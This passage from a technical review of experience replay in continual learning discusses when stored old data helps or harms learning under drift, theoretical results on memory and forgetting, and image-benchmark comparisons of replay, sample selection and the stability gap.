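|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 100 readings | 24.50 | 0.01 | 24.51 |
| Average of 10 drawn at random from the 100 | 24.50 | 0.86 | 25.36 |
| Half weight on all 100, half on the last five | 6.63 | 0.06 | 6.69 |
| Average of the last 20 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Average of the last five | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
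| Latest reading only | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A ten-slot reservoir would hold the random ten. Expanding it to hold all 100 readings removes only about 3% of the error, because nearly all of the error is bias. Giving recent data half the weight helps much more but is still far worse than ignoring the distant past. Some history is still useful. Averaging the last k readings gives an error of 0.0025(k − 1)² + 1/k, which is lowest at k = 6 and is below the error of the latest reading alone for k from 2 to 20.

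Replaying old data can make a network worse at learning new tasks even when nothing drifts. In *Understanding the Role of Rehearsal Scale in Continual Learning*, He, Bai and Yang (2026) split an image dataset into 20 tasks and measured the error on each task just after training on it. The error on the last task was 1.01 without replay, 1.05 with a 5% buffer, 1.12 with 10% and 1.27 with 50%. It rose with buffer size at all seven points they report. In the objective they analyse, the loss is a sum over all stored examples, so a larger memory also has more weight.

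Their theory is less convincing than this measurement. For a linear model with fewer weights than training examples, they give the expected error on the current task as

pσ² / (n + s − p − 1)

where p is the number of weights, σ² the noise variance, n the number of current examples and s the number of stored ones. This has no term for how much the tasks differ, so it implies that old data always help with the current task. That can be true only if the stored labels follow the current task's rule. For the average of all 100 sensor readings, the formula would give an error of about 0.01, when the true figure is 24.5.

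### When old readings remain useful

The sensor learner did badly with old data because it could only estimate one constant. If it also receives the step number and fits a straight line to all 100 readings, its expected squared error at step 100 falls to about 0.04, a sixth of the error from using only the last five. The error falls because the early readings now help estimate the slope. This works only while the trend stays straight, and the learner would do badly after a sudden turn.

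Old data also help when earlier conditions return. Suppose the mean is 0 by day and 10 by night, and each reading is labelled day or night. After 50 readings of each, the average of the daytime readings has an expected squared error of 1/50, or 0.02. A learner that kept only the last five readings, all from the night, would start the next day with an error of about 100. Even without labels, one new reading near 0 identifies the daytime condition, because the two means are ten standard deviations apart. A learner with a memory can then return to its old estimate at once, while one without must estimate the mean from new readings, with an error of 1 after the first and 0.2 after the fifth.

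In both examples an extra input removes the conflict. A model that knows the step or the time of day can be right about every period, so minimising J_t does not worsen performance on current data. Photographs often contain this information. A kitten looks different from an adult cat, and a network with enough capacity can learn to label both. But the newsletter that a reader used to call junk looks the same as before, so its old and new labels conflict unless the model also sees the date or something else that reveals the change. The criticism is therefore strongest under real drift that the input does not reveal.

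If old conditions return often enough, training on the stream already provides some rehearsal. According to *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025), earlier analyses and experiments found that forgetting diminishes over time when tasks recur in a cycle or in random order, and the paper proves a faster rate for random order in linear regression. The proof assumes that one set of weights solves every task. Replay should help most when old conditions return rarely but still matter.

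### Perfect memory and computational hardness

In *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) determine how much a learner must remember to forget nothing. They consider a very general learner, which can carry forward its weights and any other information from one task to the next. For each task, a criterion such as an average loss below some threshold determines which weights are acceptable. The learner is optimal if, after every task, its weights are acceptable for all the tasks so far, for any sequence of permitted tasks.

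Suppose a model has one weight between 0 and 1. Any value from 0.2 to 0.6 solves task 1, and training on it gives 0.3. Values from 0.5 to 0.9 solve task 2, so only values from 0.5 to 0.6 solve both. A learner that keeps only the 0.3 from task 1 can't find this range, because it has no record that 0.55 solves task 1 and 0.8 doesn't.

A learner has perfect memory, in the paper's sense, if it can reconstruct at least one solution from each group of solutions that earlier tasks have not ruled out and that no permitted task could tell apart. By the theorem, an optimal learner needs perfect memory if two conditions hold. The permitted tasks must be varied enough that, for any group, some sequence of them would single it out, and the learner's record of remaining solutions must never include one that earlier tasks have ruled out.

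In the one-weight model, a learner can keep a perfect memory of past tasks by storing only the two ends of the surviving range, rather than every example, however many tasks have gone by. With millions of weights and irregular acceptable sets, this record could grow with each task.

The hardness theorem concerns the search for acceptable weights. Finding a point where two sets overlap is at least as hard as deciding whether they overlap. Knoblauch and colleagues conclude that if the acceptable sets can include every polytope (a shape with flat faces), deciding whether they overlap is NP-complete, which makes optimal continual learning NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

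Their own illustration does not support this well. It uses a linear model that passes a task if every prediction is within ε of the correct value. Each example then contributes two linear inequalities, and linear programming can find weights that satisfy them all in polynomial time. A learner that stored all the examples could therefore solve the illustration efficiently. How hard it is to intersect polytopes depends on how the learner describes them, and a list of inequalities makes it easy.

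The two theorems imply less about approximate learners than the paper's title might suggest. Both concern a guarantee that the learner meets a strict criterion on every task in every permitted sequence. They do not establish how much accuracy a learner loses if its memory is small, or how hard typical sequences are. Fitting a neural network to one fixed dataset is also NP-hard in general, yet people do it routinely. Knoblauch and colleagues note that many NP-hard problems have fast approximate methods with guarantees, though none existed for continual learning when they wrote.

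They treat replay as one such shortcut. It turns the sequence of tasks into "a single (albeit consecutively modified) task", and it should work if that combined task is easy to solve and its solutions resemble those that pass every task separately. They also argue that the need for perfect memory explains why replay outperformed methods that penalise changes to important weights. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it, since those penalties also roughly record which solutions are acceptable.

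Like J_t, the definition of optimality assumes that the learner must still pass every past task. If the newsletter is junk in one task and wanted in a later one, no weights can classify it correctly in both, so no learner can be optimal in this sense.

### How a replayed example can increase forgetting

Replaying a few old examples can increase forgetting even when those examples are still entirely valid. Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* for linear regression without noise, where one set of weights fits every task but each task has too few independent examples to determine all the weights. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) had already shown in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* that substantial forgetting can occur in this setting.

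Training here runs until the loss on the current data is zero. Gradient descent then ends at the solution closest to where it started. In symbols, if w* is the common solution and w_t the weights after task t,

w_t − w* = P_t(w_(t−1) − w*)

where P_t projects onto the directions that task t leaves free. The current examples remove all error in the directions they determine, and whatever error lies in the free directions stays.

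A small case shows what can go wrong. A model has three weights, starting at (0, 0, 0), and predicts by multiplying each input number by its weight and summing. The old task has ten copies of an example A = (1, 0, 0) and one example B = (1, 1, 1), all with the correct answer 0, so the starting weights fit them perfectly. The new task has one example, (0, 0, 1), with the correct answer 1.

| Replayed with the new example | Final weights | Error on each A | Error on B | Sum of squared errors |
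|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One A | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | (−½, −½, 1) | ½ | 0 | 2.5 |
| One A and B | (0, −1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without replay, the third weight rises to 1 and makes the prediction for B wrong. Replaying B corrects it, but the smallest correction splits the change between the first two weights, when only the second should have moved. The ten A examples depend only on the first weight, so moving it raises the total error. Replaying an A example alongside B keeps the first weight fixed.

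Choosing the example at random doesn't avoid the problem. With one random old example, the expected total is (10 · 1 + 1 · 2.5)/11 = 1.14, slightly worse than no replay. With two examples, it is 0.82. Forgetting therefore rises and then falls as the memory grows.

Mahdaviyeh and colleagues prove much stronger versions. In their worst case, forgetting without replay shrinks towards zero as the number of tasks grows, but replaying a single badly chosen example keeps it at a constant level. They also prove that, for some pairs of tasks, replaying randomly chosen old examples increases expected forgetting, even when the number of replayed examples grows in proportion to the number of weights.

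The random case depends on angles. Suppose each of two tasks leaves just one direction free, and φ is the angle between those directions. The largest possible forgetting is then proportional to

cos²φ · (1 − cos²φ)

Forgetting is zero when the angle between the two tasks' free directions is 0° or 90°, and highest at 45°. Two tasks with almost the same free direction therefore cause little forgetting. Replaying an example removes some of the second task's freedom, and the direction that remains may be closer to 45° from the first task's, which would increase forgetting. If the angle is already at least 45°, replay can't increase forgetting when averaged over possible solutions w*. It is also harmless if there would be no forgetting without it.

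The same pattern appeared beyond linear models, in a network with one hidden layer trained on the constructed tasks. In a test with handwritten digits, a network learned to tell 0 from 6 and then 1 from 7. Replaying two examples made forgetting worse, and replay helped only with four or more. When the network instead learned to tell 0 from 1 and then 6 from 7, replay always helped.

These proofs show that harmful cases exist, but not how common they are. Deep networks in practice also learn their own features, train on noisy data, seldom reach exactly zero loss on each task, and usually replay far more than a handful of examples. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues point out that in another linear analysis, with examples in random directions and one shared rule, forgetting falls steadily as the memory grows. In practice, a very small memory may leave out the examples that keep a correction from making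 something else worse. Drift doesn't cause this harm, since every old label in the setting remains correct.

### Replaying old tasks after the new one

Instead of mixing stored examples into each batch, a trainer could finish the new task and then go back over the old ones in turn. Deng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning*, compare the two methods in linear regression, again with more weights than examples. Each task has its own correct weights, so the distance between two tasks' correct weights measures how different the tasks are.

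Mixing old and new examples can do harm when nearly identical inputs have conflicting answers. If a new example (1, 0) has the answer 1 and an old example (1, 0.1) has the answer 0, the only weights that fit both are (1, −10), and the large second weight would ruin many other predictions. Training on the new example and then the old one gives moderate weights of roughly (0.01, −0.10), but the prediction for the new example falls from 1 to 0.01.

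For two tasks, Deng and colleagues show that expected forgetting has the form

c_1 · ‖w_1*‖² + c_2 · ‖w_1* − w_2*‖² + a noise term

Mixed training has the smaller c_1 and sequential training the smaller c_2. Mixed training therefore works better when tasks are similar and noise is low, while sequential training works better once the tasks differ enough. The same holds for the average error over both tasks. With more than two tasks, the formulas become too complicated for an exact rule, and the proof covers an extreme case in which the correct weights of all tasks are at right angles.

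Neither measure isolates adaptation, so a method that finishes training on old data could score well on both and still do worse on incoming data.

The analysis assumes Gaussian inputs, training to zero loss, and a memory of examples that the model has never trained on. Real replay memories hold examples the network has already seen, often many times. Deng and colleagues also tested deep networks, using a hybrid method that kept mixed batches for most old tasks and replayed only the least similar one afterwards. With 20 tasks made from CIFAR-100, average accuracy rose from 68.0% to 72.3%. The network knew which task each test image came from, so the result does not carry over directly to class-incremental learning. It is better evidence for adding a pass over conflicting old data than for abandoning mixed batches.

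### A bound on the gap between stored and unseen data

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Drift and Dependence*, ask how far the replay objective Ĵ can be from the joint objective J after training. Suppose there are T tasks, with s stored examples from each old one and n from the current one. For any chosen layer of the network, they prove that the expected gap is at most

(T − 1) · √(2σ²K) + √(2σ²I / N)

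where σ limits how widely the loss can vary. K measures how much the layer's representation of stored examples differs from its representation of the whole task. The paper calls this difference drift, but it is unrelated to concept drift. It arises because the network has fitted its features to the stored examples. I measures how strongly the layers above depend on the particular training data, plus the statistical dependence among the examples themselves.

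N is an effective sample size:

N = 1 / [(T − 1)/s + 1/n]

With ten tasks, 10 stored examples from each old task and 1,000 current examples, N is only 1.1. Increasing the current examples to a million would hardly change N, while storing 100 examples per old task would raise it to 11. Because N depends mostly on the small stored sets, halving this part of the bound takes about four times as much memory for a fixed I.

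A controlled test with a linear model and eight synthetic tasks roughly confirmed the prediction that the gap shrinks in proportion to s^(−0.5). The measured exponent was −0.44, with a 95% interval from −0.50 to −0.39. However, the gap per task rose from 0.0045 with two tasks to 0.0156 with 16, while the sample-size factor, on the same scale, should have fallen. The growth must come from K and I, which are much harder to know in advance.

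The choice of layer matters because K is zero at the input, where the stored pictures are a fair sample of the task, while the dependence on the layers above disappears at the output. A related bound suggests protecting a layer in the middle, and in residual networks with 10 to 34 layers the estimated best layer was always in the interior. But the quantity behind that estimate, the mismatch at a layer multiplied by how strongly the layers above amplify it, was at best a weak predictor of forgetting. Agreement between old and new gradients predicted forgetting much better for ordinary replay and DER++, where networks forgot less when the gradients agreed more, with correlations from −0.65 to −0.95. For iCaRL the correlation was close to zero and had the wrong sign.

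The proof assumes that tasks are independent and have clear boundaries, and that the memory holds an equal random sample from each. A reservoir on a gradually changing stream meets none of these conditions. The more detailed treatment of I applies to an optimiser that adds random noise to every step, unlike ordinary training. In deep networks, one of the worst-case factors is too large by many orders of magnitude, so the bound helps predict how errors scale but gives no useful numerical guarantee. The bound also measures distance from J, the objective in which nothing expires. By that measure, the average of all 100 sensor readings does very well because it closely matches the average of the past.

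## Experiments on image benchmarks

Theory does not establish how well replay works in an ordinary network with a small memory. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on image benchmarks that compare replay with training on new data alone.

### One picture per class

In 2019 Chaudhry and colleagues tested very small memories on four benchmarks. Permuted MNIST scrambles the pixels of handwritten digits in a different fixed way for each task. Split CIFAR and Split miniImageNet each divide 100 classes of photographs into tasks of five, and Split CUB divides 200 bird species into tasks of ten. After setting aside three tasks for tuning, they trained on 20 tasks for Permuted MNIST and 17 for each of the other benchmarks. The network saw each new picture once, and each training step combined 10 new examples with 10 stored ones. The tests were task-incremental, so on Split CIFAR the network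 had to choose among only five classes.

The table gives average accuracy in percent. The largest memory held 15 examples per class for the digits, 13 for the photographs and 10 for the birds.

| Benchmark | No memory | One per class, ring buffer | One per class, reservoir | Largest, ring buffer | Largest, reservoir | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 53.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 83 |
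| Split CIFAR | 40.6 | 56.2 | 53.1 | 64.3 | 68.5 | 68.3 |
| Split miniImageNet | 34.7 | 49.0 | 44.4 | 55.9 | 61.3 | 62.4 |
| Split CUB | 55.7 | 65.0 | 61.7 | 75.5 | 76.5 | 65.6 |

On Split CIFAR, replaying a memory of 85 pictures raised accuracy by about 15 points. A method that penalises changes to important weights scored 41.2%, hardly better than no protection. With 13 pictures per class, or 2.6% of the training data, replay scored about 28 points higher than either. A-GEM, which uses the memory only to constrain updates, reached 63.1% with the same memory size.

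At one slot per class, the reservoir did worse than the ring buffer on all four benchmarks because it often lost whole classes. At three slots per class the two were close, and at the largest memory size the reservoir was ahead on all four, though only slightly on the digits and birds. With one slot per class, it hardly mattered which picture was stored as long as every class had one. Two other rules, which picked the pictures nearest to the centre of a class or of a cluster within it, scored within half a point of the ring buffer on Split CIFAR.

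Replay beat joint training by 11 points on the bird images, so joint training is not a true upper bound here. One possible reason is that replay trained on the stored images many times.

These averages combine how well the network learned each task with how much it kept. The forgetting scores make it possible to separate the two. By the definitions of average accuracy A and average forgetting F, the mean of the tasks' best accuracies is

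A + F · (T − 1)/T

On Split CIFAR this is about 66% without memory, 68% with one picture per class in a ring buffer, and 73% with 13 per class in a reservoir. The first two figures are too close to distinguish, given the variation between runs, but there is no sign that replay hindered the learning of new tasks. On a different image benchmark, however, He and colleagues found that larger buffers raised the error on the newest task.

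### Telling all the classes apart

Small memories look much less impressive when the network must choose among all the classes seen so far. In *Rethinking Experience Replay*, Buzzega and colleagues ran class-incremental tests with a memory of 200 examples. They split CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, into five pairs of classes and trained for 50 passes over each pair. Plain replay scored 24.1%, against 19.6% without memory and 92.1% for joint training. That memory held 20 pictures per class, more than any that Chaudhry and colleagues used. On CIFAR-100, replay scored 9.7%, only a point more than training without it. Replay did far better on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, where one pass over each task gave 72.5% with replay and 20.1% without.

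Buzzega and colleagues blamed overfitting to the memory, a bias towards the newest classes and poor balance in the reservoir. They proposed five fixes. Three of them change how the memory works: a fresh random crop or flip each time a picture is replayed, balanced reservoir sampling, and a preference for overwriting low-loss examples. Another corrects the scores of the newest classes. If o is the network's score for a class from the latest task, the corrected score is

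q = α · o + β

and the trainer fits α and β to the memory at the end of each task. Older classes keep their original scores. The remaining fix shortens the training steps throughout the run, until they are about a sixth of their initial length.

| Fixes added in turn, 200 slots | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 24.1 | 9.7 |
| Fresh crop or flip at each replay | 44.8 | 13.9 |
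| Corrected scores for the newest classes | 49.3 | 17.7 |
| Shrinking steps | 51.0 | 20.3 |
| Balanced reservoir | 52.8 | 20.6 |
| Overwriting of low-loss examples | 59.2 | 21.3 |

On CIFAR-10, varying the replayed pictures brought more than half of the total gain. Because the fixes were added one at a time in a fixed order, the table doesn't measure what each would do alone. The fixes don't help every method. With 1,000 memory slots on CIFAR-10, fresh crops and flips cut GEM's accuracy from 36.7% to 20.3%, perhaps because GEM then protected performance on altered pictures instead of the originals.

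The shrinking steps raise the score, but on a stream that never ends, steps that kept shrinking would eventually leave the model unable to adapt. Buzzega and colleagues argue that the best way to preserve old knowledge is to learn nothing new, and shorter steps move the network in that direction. The benchmark doesn't measure this drawback because it ends after ten tasks, too soon for the shrinking to do harm.

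Even with all five fixes and 1,000 memory slots, replay reached 71.0% on CIFAR-10, 21 points below joint training, and 36.1% on CIFAR-100, 35 points below.

A trainer who must not keep real pictures can train a second network to generate substitutes. Krawczyk and Gepperth, in *An analysis of best-practice strategies for replay and rehearsal in continual learning*, compared this with storing 50 examples per class. On MNIST, with the digits learned in five pairs, accuracy was 93% with the best generator and 76% with stored examples. On CIFAR-10, where both methods used features from a separately trained network, accuracy was 44% with the best generator and 62% with stored examples. Generated substitutes therefore seem to be a good replacement for stored examples when the pictures are simple, but to give much lower accuracy on photographs.

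### Training on the memory alone

In 2020, Prabhu, Torr and Dokania introduced GDumb, an extreme form of replay that trains only on stored examples. It fills the memory with equal numbers of examples per class and does not train while the stream arrives. When predictions are needed, it trains a new network from scratch. According to Verwimp and colleagues, GDumb outperformed a wide range of continual learning methods.

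With 1,000 slots on CIFAR-10, a learner that trains only on its stored examples never trains on 98% of the 50,000 training pictures. If it still beats methods that train on all of them, those methods gain very little from the rest of the stream. Such a result also means that a high score on the benchmark can come from a good sample and enough training on it, without continual learning.

Verwimp and colleagues suggest that GDumb succeeds because it trains a new network, which isn't tied to an earlier solution. In their account, a network trained with replay stays close to its solution for the first task, and as tasks are added, fewer settings of the weights near that solution suit all of them. They also object that GDumb carries nothing over from one task to the next, which reduces continual learning to choosing a sample. The objection is fair, but it also applies to the benchmarks, since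 a method that does only this scores well on them.

### Selected examples against random ones

Papers from 2025 and 2026 find mostly modest gains from choosing the replay sample carefully.

Krutsylo (2025), in *Non-Uniform Memory Sampling in Experience Replay*, kept the memory's contents fixed across trials and changed only how often the trainer drew each stored example. Each trial compared 50 random sets of sampling weights with uniform retrieval. At least one of the 50 always did significantly better, across several memory sizes, networks and datasets. This is weak evidence for non-uniform retrieval, because Krutsylo identified the winning weights by their final accuracy, which a trainer can't know in advance. Some of the advantage is also probably luck. Among 50 equally good options whose scores vary at random, the best scores on average more than two standard deviations above the mean.

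Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, asked whether to store typical or unusual pictures. They call a picture memorised if a network labels it correctly only when that picture was in the training data. The memorisation score of picture i is

P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)

An odd-looking cat may score close to 1, while an ordinary one scores close to 0 because the network can learn the same thing from other cats. Estimating the scores took 250 networks, so the researchers chose what to store using a substitute that needed less computation: the training step from which the network always labelled the picture correctly. Networks tend to learn typical pictures early and unusual ones late, but the substitute correlated only moderately with the full score.

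On CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks and with 500 memory slots, storing the pictures learned earliest gave 25.9% accuracy, compared with 22.1% for a plain reservoir and 17.3% for storing the pictures learned latest. On CIFAR-10, storing the earliest-learned pictures was less than a point better than the reservoir, well within the variation between runs, while storing the latest-learned ones was 14 points worse. A bad selection rule can therefore lower accuracy much more than a good one raises it.

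On CIFAR-100, all three policies had nearly the same mean best accuracy per task, 80% to 81%, so the choice of stored pictures affected what the network remembered but not how well it first learned. Changing the loss function had a larger effect than changing the pictures. With the same 500 slots, DER++ scored 33.9%, or 38.3% when it stored typical pictures.

Storing unusual pictures does less harm as the memory grows. At 20,000 slots, enough for 40% of the training set, storing early-learned or mid-range pictures made almost no difference. Reserving a tenth of that space for unusual pictures added at most 0.4 points, less than the variation between runs. Kozal and colleagues conclude that a network needs unusual examples to match joint training, but that other examples matter more when the memory is small.

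This seems to conflict with the six-point gain that Buzzega and colleagues got on CIFAR-10 by keeping high-loss examples, but the two scores measure different things. A picture learned late was hard from the start, while one with a high loss now may be an ordinary picture that the network is beginning to forget. Neither paper tests this explanation.

The most elaborate of the recent methods is CARES, from Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *CARES*. It gives each class an equal share of the memory and uses a frozen network, trained beforehand on the large ImageNet collection, to turn each candidate picture i into a feature vector z_i. Within each class it then looks for a set S that makes

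F(S) = Σ_i max over j in S of [ s_j · sim(z_i, z_j) ]

as large as possible. Here sim is the similarity of two feature vectors, and s_j is a weight that is low for outliers and for pictures with many near-duplicates. F is large when every candidate resembles something in the memory. Because the frozen network never changes, the trainer doesn't need the losses or gradients of the network that is learning.

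Shanbhag and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately. The table shows average accuracy in percent on CIFAR-100, split into 20 tasks, with 100 memory slots and the task known at test time.

| Storage method | Balanced stream | Unbalanced stream | Some wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.0 | 44.7 | 58.8 |
| Random, equal share per class | 59.5 | 52.9 | 59.4 |
| Coverage without equal shares | 59.8 | 46.7 | 60.7 |
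| CARES | 61.5 | 54.9 | 62.1 |

On the unbalanced stream, CARES beat random storage by 10 points, but using equal shares with random storage was enough to gain eight. On the balanced stream, CARES beat random storage by only 2.5 points, and its score had a standard deviation of 1.5. One selection method from 2022 scored 52.6% on the balanced stream, well below random storage, despite its extra computation.

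CARES gained more on Tiny-ImageNet, where it scored 49.5% on the balanced stream against 42.1% for random storage. But Tiny-ImageNet is made of downsized ImageNet images, and the frozen network that selects examples was trained on ImageNet's labels. The gain may be smaller on data that the network was not trained on.

In class-incremental tests on CIFAR-100, CARES scored 14.3% with 200 memory slots and 25.2% with 2,000, while ordinary replay scored 11.7% and 20.8%. Ten times as much memory raised ordinary replay's score by nine points, while better selection added three to four. For an image classifier with cheap storage, it makes sense to balance the classes first, then enlarge the memory, and only then try to select better images.

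### How memorised examples still help

Chaudhry and colleagues confirmed that a network trained repeatedly on a few pictures memorises them, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had feared. Their network first learned upright digits, reaching 85% accuracy on test digits, and then trained on rotated digits while replaying ten stored upright ones, one per class. Its loss on those ten soon fell to almost zero.

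The ten stored digits remained useful even though the model memorised them. Training on them alone cut accuracy on upright test digits from 85% to 40%. But training on them together with the rotated digits gave higher accuracy on upright digits than training on the rotated digits alone, at every angle tested. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that the new data acts as a regulariser, ruling out solutions that fit the ten pictures and little else. The benefit depends on how similar the two tasks are. At the angle where they conflicted most, the combination gave only 30%, worse than the ten digits alone, because a heavily rotated digit can look like a different upright one.

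Verwimp and colleagues disagreed in 2021 that the overfitting was harmless. They trained on the first five tasks of three benchmarks, with one output layer for all classes and 50 to 100 stored pictures per task. Compared with no memory, replay raised average accuracy by 60 points on MNIST, 9 on CIFAR-10 and 7 on mini-ImageNet. They then tested whether replay keeps the network in the low-loss region it found first. With w_1 for the weights after the first task and w_5 for those after the fifth, they measured the first task's loss along the straight line

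(1 − α) · w_1 + α · w_5, for α from 0 to 1

In 100 runs on mini-ImageNet, with different starting weights and memories, the loss never rose to a peak along the line and then fell, as it would have if the network had moved to a separate solution. There was also no peak between two networks that had replayed different random memories.

The first task's loss on test pictures rose all the way along the path to w_5, while its loss on the stored pictures stayed near zero. The absence of a barrier therefore doesn't mean the network still performed well.

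Verwimp and colleagues tried to move the network away from the edge of the low-loss region with 1 to 20 extra training steps on the memory alone after each task. With 100 slots in total, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 82.3% on MNIST and from 25.7% to 29.8% on mini-ImageNet, but only from 46.7% to 47.4% on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 slots, the gains were 1.6, 0.8 and 0.1 points. Networks overfit larger memories less, so the smaller gains support their explanation, although they trained for ten passes per task to make overfitting worse.

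The two papers conflict less than they appear to. Both found that replaying a handful of stored images is far better than replaying none, but the network still does worse on the old task than its near-zero loss on those images suggests.

### The stability gap

Most experiments test the network only at the end of each task, which hides a temporary failure. When a new task starts, accuracy on old tasks can drop sharply within a few steps and then recover as training continues. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars discovered the drop by testing after every step and named it the stability gap.

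The analysis by Verwimp and colleagues suggests that this happens because the network already fits its stored examples closely, so the much larger gradients of the new examples dominate the first steps, even when they make up only half of each batch.

Replaying all the old data doesn't remove this cause, as a model with two weights, a and b, shows. The old task has one example, for which the model predicts a − b and the correct answer is 0. The new task has one example, for which it predicts a and the correct answer is 1. Setting both weights to 1 solves both tasks. Training starts at a = b = 0, where the model's prediction for the old example is already correct. Each step counts both examples equally, and training uses half the squared error as the loss and a step length of 1.

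| Step | a | b | Error on old example | Error on new example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The old example has no effect on the first step because its gradient is zero, and b starts to follow a only once that example has an error. Without replay, a would jump to 1 while b stayed at 0, and the old error would remain at 1 permanently.

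Deep networks behave in a similar way. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven later found the stability gap even when they replayed all the old data. A larger memory budget therefore doesn't remove the gap, and the fix has to change how the network takes its steps, for example by making the first ones shorter. The gap matters little if a company trains a model offline and releases it afterwards, but it matters more if people use the model while it learns, because its performance on familiar inputs would be worst just after it starts learning something new.

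### What joint training adds besides retention

Researchers usually blame forgetting for most of the performance gap between continual learning and joint training. Some also blame loss of plasticity, a trained network's declining ability to learn new things. In 2026 Hess and colleagues measured how much of the gap remains when nothing is forgotten. They attribute the remainder to co-observation, the benefit of having different data available in the same period of training.

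In a small experiment with digits, a network first learns to tell odd from even on clean digits, then small from large on noisy ones. It is then tested on telling odd from even on noisy digits, which requires something from each task. A network that trains on the tasks separately learns to handle noise only as well as it needs to for telling small from large. A network that trains on both together can develop features that serve both purposes, and it did better on the test than even a system that had kept everything from the separate stages.

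The main experiments use random quarters of a single image dataset, called chunks, so neither the classes nor their appearance change over time. There are four baselines:

- Naive sequential training continues with the same network from chunk to chunk, using only the current chunk.
- The ensemble saves a frozen copy of that network after every chunk and joins the features from all the copies. It cannot forget, because no saved copy ever changes.
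- Incremental joint training also continues with the same network, but trains on all the chunks so far.
- Offline joint training starts a new network on all the data at once.

Hess and colleagues tested only the network's features. After each chunk they froze the network and trained a new linear classifier on its features, using labelled pictures from the whole dataset. This removes the bias towards recent classes that affects ordinary tests. The ensemble has four times as many features as a single network, so they also compressed its features to the same number as a single network's, which changed its final score by at most a point.

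The table gives accuracy in percent after the fourth chunk. ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, and Barlow Twins and I-JEPA are methods for learning features from unlabeled images.

| Training | CIFAR-100, with labels | ImageNet-100, with labels | ImageNet-100, Barlow Twins | ImageNet-100, I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sequential | 64.6 | 78.3 | 69.3 | 53.8 |
| Ensemble | 70.4 | 80.6 | 71.3 | 59.8 |
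| Incremental joint | 74.3 | 82.8 | 73.5 | 62.6 |
| Offline joint | 75.2 | 83.7 | 76.4 | 69.4 |

The difference between the first two rows measures forgetting, the next difference measures co-observation, and the last measures the loss of plasticity. On CIFAR-100, these differences are 5.7, 3.9 and 0.9 points, so preventing all forgetting would recover little more than half of the 10.5 points that separate naive from offline joint training. With I-JEPA, they are 6.0, 2.8 and 6.7 points, so the loss of plasticity is the largest. The gap between the ensemble and incremental joint training also persisted when Hess and colleagues split ImageNet-100 into 8 or 12 chunks.

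They then added replay on ImageNet-100, storing about 3%, 15% or 30% of each past chunk. They also tested distillation from an earlier version of the network, using only new images.

| Method | With labels | Barlow Twins | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, 3% stored | 79.4 | 69.7 | 54.8 |
| Replay, 15% stored | 80.6 | 71.6 | 56.6 |
| Replay, 30% stored | 81.3 | 72.6 | 60.2 |
| Distillation | 79.9 | 72.1 | not tested |

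With labels, the 3% memory recovered half of what naive training lost through forgetting, and the 15% memory matched the ensemble. At 30%, replay outperformed the ensemble, which suggests that it did more than prevent forgetting. All runs had the same number of training steps, so extra training can't explain the gain.

The size of this benefit is less certain. Hess and colleagues describe the 30% memory as closing half the gap between the ensemble and incremental joint training. Going by the final scores, it closed about a third of the gap with labels, 60% for Barlow Twins and 14% for I-JEPA. The I-JEPA gain is within the margin of error, and the 15% memory scored three points below the ensemble for I-JEPA.

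They interpret distillation as a method that retains knowledge but can't supply co-observation. The result with labels fits this interpretation, since distillation ended slightly below the ensemble. With Barlow Twins, however, distillation ended 0.8 points above the ensemble, a gap several times the standard error. Either distillation adds something besides retention, or the ensemble is a slightly imperfect substitute for a network that never forgets.

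The ensemble may be a poor stand-in because its copies come from a network that was forgetting as it trained. The third copy may have learned less from its chunk because the network had already lost useful features from the first. Hess and colleagues tested this by building an ensemble from networks trained with distillation, which forget less. The new ensemble was no better with labels and only marginally better with Barlow Twins, and it still fell well short of incremental joint training.

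Another explanation, which is harder to exclude, is that the separate stages may overfit more because they have less variety to learn from. On CIFAR-100, each separate stage makes about 100 passes over the same 12,500 pictures, while the last stage of incremental joint training uses the same number of steps to make about 25 passes over 50,000. For random chunks of one dataset, this explanation may be much the same as co-observation, but it would mean that the benefit comes more from the amount of data than from links between particular pictures. The test with noisy digits is better evidence for such links, though it is small and artificial.

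These results partly answer the criticism that replay only imitates training on a fixed dataset, because the imitation produces features that perfect retention would not. Better features could also help with future data, but the experiments do not test future data that differs from the past. The results also support the critics' point that complete replay does not restore the ability to learn. Incremental joint training replays every old picture and still ends 0.9 to 6.7 points below a network trained from scratch.

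### Old classes that never change

The standard splits are artificial in ways that affect the scores. Krawczyk and Gepperth consider it unrealistic that every task adds the same number of new classes, since a system that already knows a lot should meet fewer new ones over time. The way the classes are divided can also change a result greatly. In their tests on MNIST, replay scored 76% with five tasks of two digits and 15% with ten tasks of one digit, storing 50 examples per class in both cases. They had not expected the second score to be so low, and they warn that even a different order of classes can change results a great deal.

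A more basic limitation is that stored examples never go out of date in these tests. Permuting or rotating the digits changes how the inputs look, but the earlier versions stay in the test with the same labels and weight. Storing more old examples therefore almost always looks like an improvement.

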